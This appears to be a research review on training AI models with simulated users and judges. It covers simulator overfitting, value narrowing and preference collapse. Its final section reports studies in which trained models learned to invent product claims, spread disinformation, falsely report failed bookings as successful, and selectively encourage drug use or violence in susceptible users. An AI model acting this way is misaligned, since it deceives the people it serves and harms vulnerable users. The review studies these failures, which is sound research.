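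| Opening | Forgiving flatmates | Other flatmates | In simulation | With real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavish apology | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 48% |
| Question about what is wrong | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Training would reinforce the apology, even though it is the worse opening with real flatmates. The simulated conversations would also contain little evidence of the mistake. If the algorithm compares them in groups of eight, about two thirds of the groups would include no unforgiving flatmate.

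Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. Verbalized Sampling has the simulator list a range of possible reactions with their probabilities, then draws one at random. This brings in less typical reactions, although they still come from the model's own predictions of how people behave. Co-Training replaces the single fixed simulator with a population of simulators that keep learning alongside the assistant, so a trick that works on one may fail on another or stop working later.

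They tested both remedies on three benchmarks. In Persuasion for Good, one speaker tries to persuade another to donate to charity. τ²-bench covers customer service, where an agent has to follow company rules while it changes orders or bookings. CooperBench tests cooperation. With simulators not used in training, Verbalized Sampling improved success by up to 9% over training against one simulator, and Co-Training by up to 14%. These are the largest improvements, not averages. A study with human users found similar gains, which suggests that variety among the simulated people helps with real ones too. Both remedies also preserved the variety in the trained model's own behaviour, which shrank when it trained against a single simulator.

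### When more training makes things worse

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, observed overfitting as it developed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The customer's temperature was 0.1 in one run, so it nearly always chose its most likely words, and 1.0 in the other, which allowed much more variation.

In training, the agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster than the agent with the more varied customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in a test, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high. The second agent's results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

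A program sets the reward in these tasks by comparing the company's database after the conversation with the correct final state, so the agent could not raise its reward by pleasing a judge. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned to phrase questions in ways that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent trained on an objective reward can therefore still learn a habit that works on only one simulated customer.

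This is also a reason for caution about their main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in that test as well as in training, though at the higher temperature. A test with the same simulator can't show whether the agent has overfitted to it.

An agent's advantage with the simulator it trained with can reverse as training continues. In an exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with a 20-billion- or 120-billion-parameter simulator did better with their own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, after four passes through the training data. After eight passes, the order had reversed. A comparison at a single point in training is therefore weak evidence about which simulator is better.

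### Errors over several turns

A simulator's wrong reaction early in a conversation also changes the rest of it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject the edit and ask for another, but an overly agreeable simulator praises it and moves on. The assistant learns to make bad edits and gets no practice at repairing them.

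They derive a limit on the resulting error. Let $J$ be the expected total reward over a conversation of $H$ turns, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for one turn, and $\delta_i$ the average difference between the simulator's and a real person's probabilities of each reaction at turn $i$. Then

$$|J_{\mathrm{real}} - J_{\mathrm{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

An early error has more weight because more turns come after it. If $\delta$ is 0.1 at every turn, the limit is 1.5 times $R_{\max}$ for five turns and 5.5 times for ten. Part of this growth occurs because more reward can be lost in a longer conversation. Wang and colleagues' algorithm gives a single reward at the end, in which case the limit grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

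The result holds for any fixed assistant, but training keeps changing the assistant, which can make a simulator less reliable. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the simulator on human conversations. This reduces $\delta$ where the recorded conversations resemble the assistant's behavior.

### What makes a simulated user realistic?

The models that developers usually prompt to play users were trained as helpful assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) says this training makes the language of simulated users uniform and assistant-like, even when the prompt describes a persona.

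The choice of simulated user has a large effect on measured performance. *MIMESIS*, a paper from Meta and two universities, reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. When three leading commercial models played the users, the agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time. Two small Qwen models that weren't trained for the role made the task harder than real users did, and the agent's success rate fell to around 48%. With simulators built for the purpose, the rate was within about 10 points of the human figure.

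The team trained its own simulator in three stages. The simulator first learned to predict what the human would write next, from 21.2 million examples. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. From these it learned to write a similar private thought, hidden from the assistant, before each message. Finally, reinforcement learning taught it 13 kinds of behaviour that make real users difficult. The most common in the records was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned (285 instances), followed by raising the requirements partway through (94). A third of the practice scenes for this stage called for no difficult behaviour, so that the simulator would not become uncooperative all the time.

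Different simulators score best on different tests of realism. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS model, two commercial models and an 8-billion-parameter simulator from OdysSim. RealUserSim compares whole simulated conversations with real ones, including how quickly users reveal information. τ-USI measures simulated users' behaviour in customer service and whether agents succeed about as often with them as with real people. The last column shows how accurately a judge tells simulated conversations from human ones, with 50% being the accuracy expected from guessing.

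| Simulator | RealUserSim | τ-USI | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS | 94.0 | 80.2 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6 | 69.3 | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 99% |
| OdysSim | 57.7 | 80.4 | 99% |

MIMESIS did best overall, but a judge could still identify it most of the time. OdysSim did as well as MIMESIS on one test but badly on another. In its last stage, MIMESIS was trained to look realistic to a judge, GPT-5.5. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* cites evidence that this kind of training can make a simulator assign lower probability to what people actually said.

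Realistic simulated users sometimes miss mistakes, as real people do. In one example from *MIMESIS*, an assistant correcting an English learner's text claimed to have added commas but hadn't. The real user thanked it and moved on. MIMESIS, simulating the user, did the same, while three commercial models pointed out the mistake. An assistant that trains only with alert users gets no practice with people who trust its errors.

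In the other example, a customer who dislikes sharing personal information wants to exchange a desk lamp. The real customer asked why the shop needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details straight away. MIMESIS exaggerated the customer's mild preference, refusing throughout and finally asking for a transfer.

### Do realistic simulators train better assistants?

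The clearest test comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. The four simulators all started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were prompted to role-play a user, and the fourth was fine-tuned on what people had written in WildChat.

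The table gives each assistant's average judge score out of 100 in conversations with a basic role-playing user and with a second simulator built from later human conversations that none of the assistants had encountered. It also gives win rates against the untrained assistant in a study with people and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

| Simulated user in training | Role-playing user | Unfamiliar human-based user | WildBench wins | Wins with people |
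|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | | |
| Role-play | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% | |
| Role-play with a random persona | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% | |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it talked to that same simulator. The gain fell to 12 points with the unfamiliar simulator, and people showed no preference for the trained assistant. All four trained assistants would seem about equally good from the first column alone.

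In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn, they saw answers from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. They also preferred the assistant trained with the human-based simulator to the one trained with basic role-play, choosing it 57.3% of the time. Its advantage over both comparison assistants is statistically significant but modest.

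WildBench probably exaggerates the advantage a little, because its requests come from the same collection of conversations as the simulator's training data. The human study doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing tasks. It also left out the two better role-playing simulators, so it doesn't show how much of the difference a good set of personas would remove.

Using a more capable model to role-play users did not produce better assistants. Assistants trained with personas played by newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters won 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons with the untrained assistant, compared with 61.3% for the original simulator. Size did help when the simulators were fine-tuned on human messages. The win rate rose from 67.9% with 7 billion parameters to 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion, and the larger simulators also predicted real users' messages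 better. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, then, realism predicts better assistants if it means closeness to real people's messages, while fluency and general ability seem to matter much less.

The experiments in *MIMESIS* suggest the same thing but did not test the agent with real people. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, then tested it with nine other simulators on eight kinds of task, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion. The average score was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. GPT-5.5, an unrealistic simulator, therefore still produced about 70% of the improvement that MIMESIS did, although training with MIMESIS gave better results with all nine simulators. Coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts and next message raised the score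 further, to 31.1.

Persuasion was an exception, even though the agent had practised it in training. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person the agent was supposed to persuade. With each of the other eight simulators, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 did worse at persuasion than the untrained agent, by 9 points on average. The agent trained with MIMESIS had almost the same average as the untrained agent, scoring higher with some simulators and lower with others. MIMESIS, the better simulator, seems to have prevented the drop in persuasion without teaching a skill that carried over.

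Another way to make role-playing users more realistic is to search for better personas. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas. The program scores well if the simulated users resemble real ones on 19 measures, such as message length and how often they push back, and if together they cover the range of real behaviour. Human annotators took these users for people 80.4% of the time. In a live study, agents trained with these simulated users had a task success rate 23% higher than that of the default baselines.

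These personas may still be too difficult. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that agents on τ²-bench succeeded with 61% of real users, compared with 70% when GPT-5.4 Mini played the user without personas and 39% when it used personas of this kind. If both results hold up, a simulator can be useful for training even when it gets the difficulty wrong, perhaps because practicing with a wide range of awkward users matters more than matching how common each kind is.

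### Would values carry over in the same way?

Most of these experiments reward the model for completing a task, such as getting a donation, changing a booking or finishing a blog post. An agent that persuades more real people to donate has learned a skill that transfers, but it may be no more honest or considerate than before.

Values may carry over with less trouble, because some norms hardly depend on how anyone reacts. An assistant should refuse to help steal from a cash register whether the user is polite or rude. In Suh and colleagues' WildBench results, the choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics and programming, where the right answer doesn't depend on who asks. It made the most difference in creative writing, where the human-based simulator led basic role-play by 12.9 points. By analogy, a model's refusal to help with theft should carry over to real users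 more easily than its tact.

Stable Alignment and MATRIX also train on finished records of their scenes, so the model can't spend hundreds of steps finding the simulated people's weak spots, as the LOGIGEN agent apparently did. But the model can still copy the simulated people's habits. For example, if simulated flatmates nearly always forgive an apology, the training data will be full of apologies.

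Harm to people outside the conversation may be harder to detect than poor service. A customer whose lamp never arrives will complain, but a flatmate humiliated by a message may never talk to the assistant that wrote it. Live studies can miss this harm too, because their participants are the assistant's users, and someone who asks for help with a sarcastic message may be delighted with the result.

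The best evidence that good conduct can carry over is the shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which an assistant trained only with simulated customers also served real ones better. But honesty was relatively easy to transfer there, because a product's features don't depend on the customer. Whether a message humiliates someone does depend on that person's reaction, which simulators often get wrong.

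## Do a model's values narrow when it is trained repeatedly on its own feedback?

Stable Alignment and MATRIX train the final model only once. SPARTA repeats the process for eight rounds, using the improved model to write the next answers and play the next judges. Each round starts with the values the model had after the previous one, so a small initial bias could grow.

Value narrowing occurs when a model comes to express a smaller range of values or opinions, usually converging on those it already expressed most often. Suppose a developer asks a model a hundred times whether to confront a flatmate about the washing-up or let it go. If the number of answers that favour confronting rises from 60 to 97 after training, the model's values have narrowed, even if no two answers share a sentence. If the split stays at 60 to 40 but every answer opens with the same phrase, the model has only lost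 variety of wording. If the answers become muddled or false, the model has lost quality, which is what researchers usually mean by model collapse. Measuring one of these problems may reveal little about the others.

Training can also be meant to narrow a model's values. For example, a model doesn't need a range of views on whether to steal from a cash register. Narrowing is a concern when it affects questions on which reasonable people disagree.

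### A toy model

Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that favour confronting the flatmate, which I will call view A. The model writes two answers, and a judge picks one for training. The judge is the same model, so it favours view A with probability $p$. An A answer wins if both answers favour A, or if the answers differ and the judge favours A. If the next model reproduces the winning answers in the same proportions, its share is

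$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,p = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

View A rises from 60% to 97% in five rounds. The table compares this with three other arrangements. In the last two rows, half the judges come from outside, and 30% of those outsiders favour A.

| Judges and rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own views, preferred answer wins | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
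| Indifferent judge | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Half outsiders, preferred answer wins | 60% | 58% | 55% | 51% | 46% | 40% | 0% |
| Half outsiders, answers kept in proportion | 60% | 45% | 38% | 34% | 32% | 31% | 30% |

If $s$ is the share of all judges who favour A, the change in one round is $p(1-p)(2s-1)$. View A therefore gains ground whenever more than half of the judges favour it. With the model as its own judge, the tipping point is 50%. If a fraction $w$ of the judges are outsiders, and a share $q$ of them favour A, the tipping point moves to

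$$p^* = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - wq}{1-w}$$

which is 70% in the table's example. The outsiders change which view wins, but one view still eliminates the other. This happens even if all the judges are outsiders and 51% of them favour A, though it would take about 150 rounds to get from 60% to 97%. To avoid it, training has to keep answers in proportion to the judges' views instead of always keeping the preferred one. Stable Alignment's contrastive loss does the opposite, since it raises the best-rated answer in each group and pushes down the rest.

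In real training, judges also score responses on tact and accuracy, which would slow the narrowing if those qualities are unrelated to the view expressed. The share would also change by chance. With 1,000 training examples, it would typically move by about 1.5 percentage points a round even if the judge's scores didn't depend on the view expressed.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in ordinary preference training. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer the other, a model that only maximises reward will always give the first answer. The paper calls the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

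The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve the problem, because it brings in the starting model's own leanings. Let $a$ be the starting model's share for one of two answers and $b$ the share of judges who prefer it. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained model's share is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

When people are evenly split between two answers, the trained model gives each answer as often as the starting model did. If the starting model gives one answer 99% of the time, the trained model gives the answer preferred by the other half of the public only 1% of the time, despite the penalty. Xiao and colleagues found that starting models are often this one-sided about pairs of their own answers. If the model is its own judge, $a$ and $b$ are equal, and 60% becomes 69%. Using the trained model as both the next starting model and the next judge raises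 this to 84%, and repeating the step raises it to 96%, so this formula narrows views faster than the toy model does. A smaller $\beta$ further strengthens the effect of the judges' preferences.

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for less probable answers. In theory, the best model then gives each answer exactly as often as the reward model's preferences imply, so a 51–49 preference produces a 51–49 split. In practice, the bonus encouraged gibberish, and they had to restrict it to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. On two small models, this version reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% and 41%. Because the method matches the reward model rather than the public, it will preserve the split among simulated judges if they supply the preferences.

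Combining many judges' preferences into one score also means choosing whose views count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions, a standard reward model ranks answers by how often judges prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 45% of judges rank a firm message first, a compromise second and a vague hint last. Another 45% rank them in reverse, and the remaining 10% prefer the compromise, then the firm message. Judges prefer the compromise to a random alternative 55% of the time, the firm message 50% and the hint 45%. The compromise therefore gets the highest reward, although only 10% of judges rank it first.

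Training can therefore narrow a model's answers towards something bland that few people object to, as well as towards the most popular view. Halpern and colleagues also point out that developers often reduce each comparison to a majority vote. This discards the size of the minority before training begins, so a 55–45 preference looks the same as a unanimous one.

### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists have studied a similar loop in people, called iterated learning, in which each learner studies examples produced by the previous one and then produces examples for the next. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Each learner starts with the same prior, meaning how plausible it finds each hypothesis before seeing any examples. It combines the prior with the examples, settles on the most probable hypothesis and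 generates new examples from it. An optional interaction phase between learning and teaching rules out hypotheses that fail at some task.

Their main theorem is that after enough generations, the learners settle on a single hypothesis, one with the highest prior probability among those that survive the interaction phase. Models inherit different values from pretraining, and these are priors of this kind. A simulated judge can act as the interaction phase, but a judge that shares the writer's leanings is unlikely to rule them out.

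Ren and colleagues tested the theory with puzzles in which a model works out which objects switch on a light. They planted a bias by calling one object "screen" and telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made it seem more plausible that the screen leaves the light off. Over the generations, the model's beliefs concentrated on fewer hypotheses, and the planted bias usually grew, especially when the examples gave only weak evidence against it.

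They also compared different checks. After repeated learning without a check, an older version of GPT-3.5 ended up with rules that explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average was 7.0 when the model checked its own rules and 7.7 when an external program that could apply the rules correctly checked them. Self-criticism therefore helped, which is encouraging for MATRIX, but the external check helped more, and simulated scenes have no equivalent of it.

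In another test, a model repeatedly invented acronyms, using its own earlier ones as examples. Only four of the first 20 examples were common words, but common words eventually made up 94% of the output. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that weren't common words, the final share of common words averaged 25%, with large differences between runs. A filter can limit a bias if the developer knows about it.

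The closest experiment to simulated feedback used direct preference optimization. In each round, Llama-2-7B wrote several answers, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and Llama trained on the best and worst. Its answers kept getting longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without much loss of helpfulness, though pushing too hard for brevity made the answers less helpful. A growing preference for individual freedom over loyalty would be much harder to spot than a change in length, which is easy to notice and correct. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some biases will stay hidden.

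*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends this research to repeated fine-tuning on ordinary text. It passes 50,000 passages from one generation to the next, far more than experiments with people, and finds that the larger number slows the amplification of biases but doesn't stop it. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* finds that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became more politically skewed, especially to the right, each time the researchers retrained it on its own news text. That loop had no judge, so a model can amplify a bias without one.

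It is unclear whether a varied group of models would behave differently. According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, most research on iterated learning assumes that all learners have the same biases, and the effect of mixed biases is an open question. SPARTA is one system with such a group, since its ten models start with different training. If the best-regarded judges have the most influence, the group could still converge on those judges' views.

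### What happens to a mixture of opinions in training

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) reports a controlled experiment that measures values directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Stable Alignment, trained models on answers to American opinion surveys. They compared two groups at a time, divided by political party, education or religion, and kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

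For each comparison, the researchers trained on some of the questions, in 25 rewordings each, and held back the rest. They built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, using five sequences of methods. These were supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a question and learns from how their rewards compare.

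The main measure is an agreement score. If a model gives the Democrats' most common answer to 70 questions and the Republicans' to 30, its Democratic agreement score is 0.7. If 60% of the training answers were Democratic, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

On the questions covered in training, all five sequences amplified the imbalance. The result held when the researchers measured the probabilities of all the options instead of just the model's top choice, when they mixed in general training data, and when they started from models already trained to follow instructions. On the held-back questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far. Agreement changed mostly as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. So the models carried a lean over to new questions but did not amplify it there.

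Reasoning before answering brought agreement much closer to the actual mixture, though the models still learned whichever lean the data had. Amplification was weakest when GRPO came last, possibly because GRPO needs differences between a model's answers. Once nearly all the answers agree, their rewards are nearly the same, and there is little left to learn from. DPO doesn't have this limit because it continues to push a fixed pair of answers apart.

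The researchers then tried to remove leanings that they had trained into Llama. The starting models' Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

| Training sequence | Amplification in the first experiment | Effect of the final stage on an existing lean |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Strong | A roughly balanced mixture removes it, whatever the starting point |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | Strong | A balanced mixture leaves most of it, and a strong lean needs a clear majority of opposing answers |
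| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Weak | Similar to DPO, except for the most extreme lean |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | Strong | Less effective than the two-stage sequences |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | The starting lean has the most lasting influence |

For some starting models, no mixture restored balance in sequences with GRPO. The sequence that amplified least was therefore also the hardest to correct. The design may partly explain this, because the three-stage models trained on the unbalanced mixture twice before the final stage, while the two-stage models trained on it only once.

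The agreement score also doesn't show how firmly a model holds a view. Among the two-stage models that ended up leaning Democratic, an instruction to give the other side's answer changed 39% of answers if the first stage had been neutral, but 14% if it had also leaned Democratic. A model trained repeatedly toward the same lean may therefore be harder to shift than its answers suggest.

Leanings also spread to other models. Liu, Xu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions each from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and pronoun resolution. Smaller models trained on those answers picked up some of their teacher's leaning, even when they came from a different model family and the answers contained no explicit opinions. A small model like the one in Stable Alignment might therefore pick up values that appear in no rating prompt from its teachers.

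These results are good evidence that one step of the loop can exaggerate an imbalance. They don't show what the full loop would do, because the opinions came from surveys and no model judged its own answers. The experiment also represents each group by its most common answer, which removes all disagreement within the group before training starts.

### Running MATRIX a second time

Pang and colleagues say that a model trained with MATRIX can keep improving itself. Their evidence comes from an experiment on what the training data should contain. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model on different combinations of data and compared its answers with the untrained model's. They then let each trained model run a new MATRIX simulation before it answered.

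| Training data | General conversation (out of 10) | Win rate after training | Win rate with MATRIX run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | | 92.0% |
| Harmless answers | 6.50 | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmless and helpful answers | 6.94 | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Harmless and helpful answers, plus records of scenes | 6.99 | 93.3% | 95.6% |

The increase from 93.3% to 95.6% is tiny, and about two more wins would account for it. The win rates appear to leave out ties, since Pang and colleagues elsewhere report 84 wins and 6 losses, or 93.3%, for the same comparison.

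The fall to 21.4% is far too large to be due to chance. Training on harmless answers alone made the model better at answering directly but much worse at simulating. It may no longer have been able to play a convincing bank robber, but we can't tell the reason from the win rates. Adding helpful answers restored some of the lost ability, and adding the records of scenes restored the rest.

In all these tests, the second simulation took place when the model answered a question, and nobody trained the model on the results, so the experiment doesn't show what repeated training does. It does suggest how a second round could go wrong, because a developer who used the model trained only on harmless answers to produce more data would probably get much worse data. That would be a loss of quality, but the win rates don't measure whether the model's range of values narrowed.

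### Does fine-tuning cause the sameness?

Two recent studies suggest that further training does not always make a model more uniform. The first, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), measures how often two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60–40 between two answers, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. If a model splits 97–3, two of its answers match 94% of the time. Its collision ratio, which is the model's rate divided by the human rate, is 94/52, or about 1.8. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's.

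They fine-tuned four models on individual answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human answers, the ratios for all four came close to 1. A theorem supports this result by showing that the gap between the two rates of agreement can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. Supervised fine-tuning aims to reduce that divergence.

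So supervised fine-tuning can restore variety when the training data contain it. But in a loop, the model learns from its own selected answers, and matching those closely would reproduce whatever narrowing the selection caused. The collision ratio also doesn't measure whether the model favors the same answers as the public, so a model that reversed the public's 60–40 split would score a perfect 1.

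This result is in some tension with the amplification that Liu, Xu and colleagues found even with supervised fine-tuning. The difference may come from the data, since Skobelev and colleagues used the full spread of individual answers, while Liu, Xu and colleagues used groups' most common answers to a small number of questions. No study has tested this explanation directly.

In the second study, *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the sameness of answers back to pretraining. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and found that the answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more similar.

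They then fine-tuned a base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. The model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics. Adding one example with its favourite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. One example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted that image only after five to seven repetitions.

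If values work the same way, a few examples will easily strengthen a common view but hardly revive a rare one. Fortier and colleagues measured ideas and metaphors rather than values, so this is only an analogy. Still, a test of repeated training should compare each round with the base model, because some of the narrowing may already be present there.

### Methods that preserve variety

Several methods select training data for variety as well as quality. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer in each training pair is the most unusual of the good ones, and the rejected answer is the most common of the poor ones. When asked for random personas, the original Llama model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The new method produced up to 45.6% more varied names, cities and occupations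 than ordinary DPO. DPO lost more variety when the model kept generating new data during training than when it trained on a fixed set, as the toy model would predict.

Developers could use this method to make simulated people less alike, reducing the risk that training overfits to one typical reaction. For opinions, though, a judge biased against a minority view may score it too low to count as good, and favouring rare answers doesn't keep views in proportion. In the toy model, a literal version of the method that always chose the rarer view would cut a 60% share to 36% in one round and raise it to 59% in the next.

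In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained a model for six rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems. With the ordinary method, the solutions became less varied with each round. The researchers prevented this by keeping solutions from all earlier rounds, removing outliers and choosing a varied selection from the rest. On one test, this increased a measure of varied wording in correct solutions by 45%, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. Keeping old answers should help with opinions too, since views that had become rare would still be available. But Qin and colleagues could check every solution against a known answer, so they could add variety without adding mistakes.

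Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) show in *Survive or Collapse* how much such a check can matter. They trained a model on programming tasks that it had set for itself. In some runs, the reward for an answer was how many of the model's other answers agreed with it. A filter that admitted only programs with a consistent output was enough to raise accuracy from about 14% to 67%. Without the filter, the answers came to agree almost perfectly while accuracy fell below 1%. Even rewards based on the programs' real output did not prevent the collapse. The model lost accuracy, which is different from a narrowing of values, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among simulated judges as a sign of progress.

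For values, the closest equivalent to the filter would be fresh judgments from real people. Those judgments would have to preserve their disagreements, or the filter itself would narrow the model's views.

None of these studies measured a model's values over several rounds of simulated social feedback. Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could take a few hundred survey questions on which people disagree and ask a model each one many times before training and after every round. One copy of the model would train on the choices of simulated judges. Another would train on random choices, to show how much of the change is due to chance and to fine-tuning itself. The researchers would need to record how often the model gives each answer, because its average rating could keep rising even as it stops giving one side of an argument.

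## Can a simulated society teach a model to deceive or exploit?

The raters in SANDBOX reward harmless and honest answers because they are prompted to. Training works just as well when a simulated society rewards sales, votes or approval, and a model can often get more of these by lying.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models wrote two versions of each message, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and picked one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's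 comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

El and Zou measured harm by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source, such as the product description, and flag problems. People who checked 100 of these verdicts agreed with 88. The table covers 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. Win rates are against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement. The other rows show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

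| | Qwen, before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama, before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| **Elections:** win rate | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
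| Populism | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| **Social media:** win rate | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

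The pattern is weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the 6.3% is a lead in win rate, not extra sales. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate. The 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is more convincing, at about 32 extra posts. Harm and success also didn't always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often while selling hardly any more, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

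El and Zou ran only one round of selection, so one would expect small increases. If 5% of pitches contain an invented detail and these pitches beat honest ones 60% of the time, their share rises to about 6% after one round and 25% after ten.

They also showed real people pairs of pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same rate as the simulated audience's. This is good evidence that persuasiveness carries over from simulated customers to real ones. It doesn't show that deception caused the improvement, because this was the model whose rate of misrepresentation barely changed.

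When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and other demographic details instead of life stories, the models again became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harm fell slightly. So what a model learns depends partly on who is in the audience.

### Learning whom to manipulate

An assistant can also adapt its behaviour to each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them, to leave out the risks of harmful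 choices, and to agree with extreme political views.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so they next made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If susceptible users reward only harmful encouragement and the others reward only good advice, a model that gives everyone good advice pleases 98% of users, but one that treats the two groups differently pleases all of them. The background descriptions initially made the susceptible users sound gullible, but the result held without this hint.

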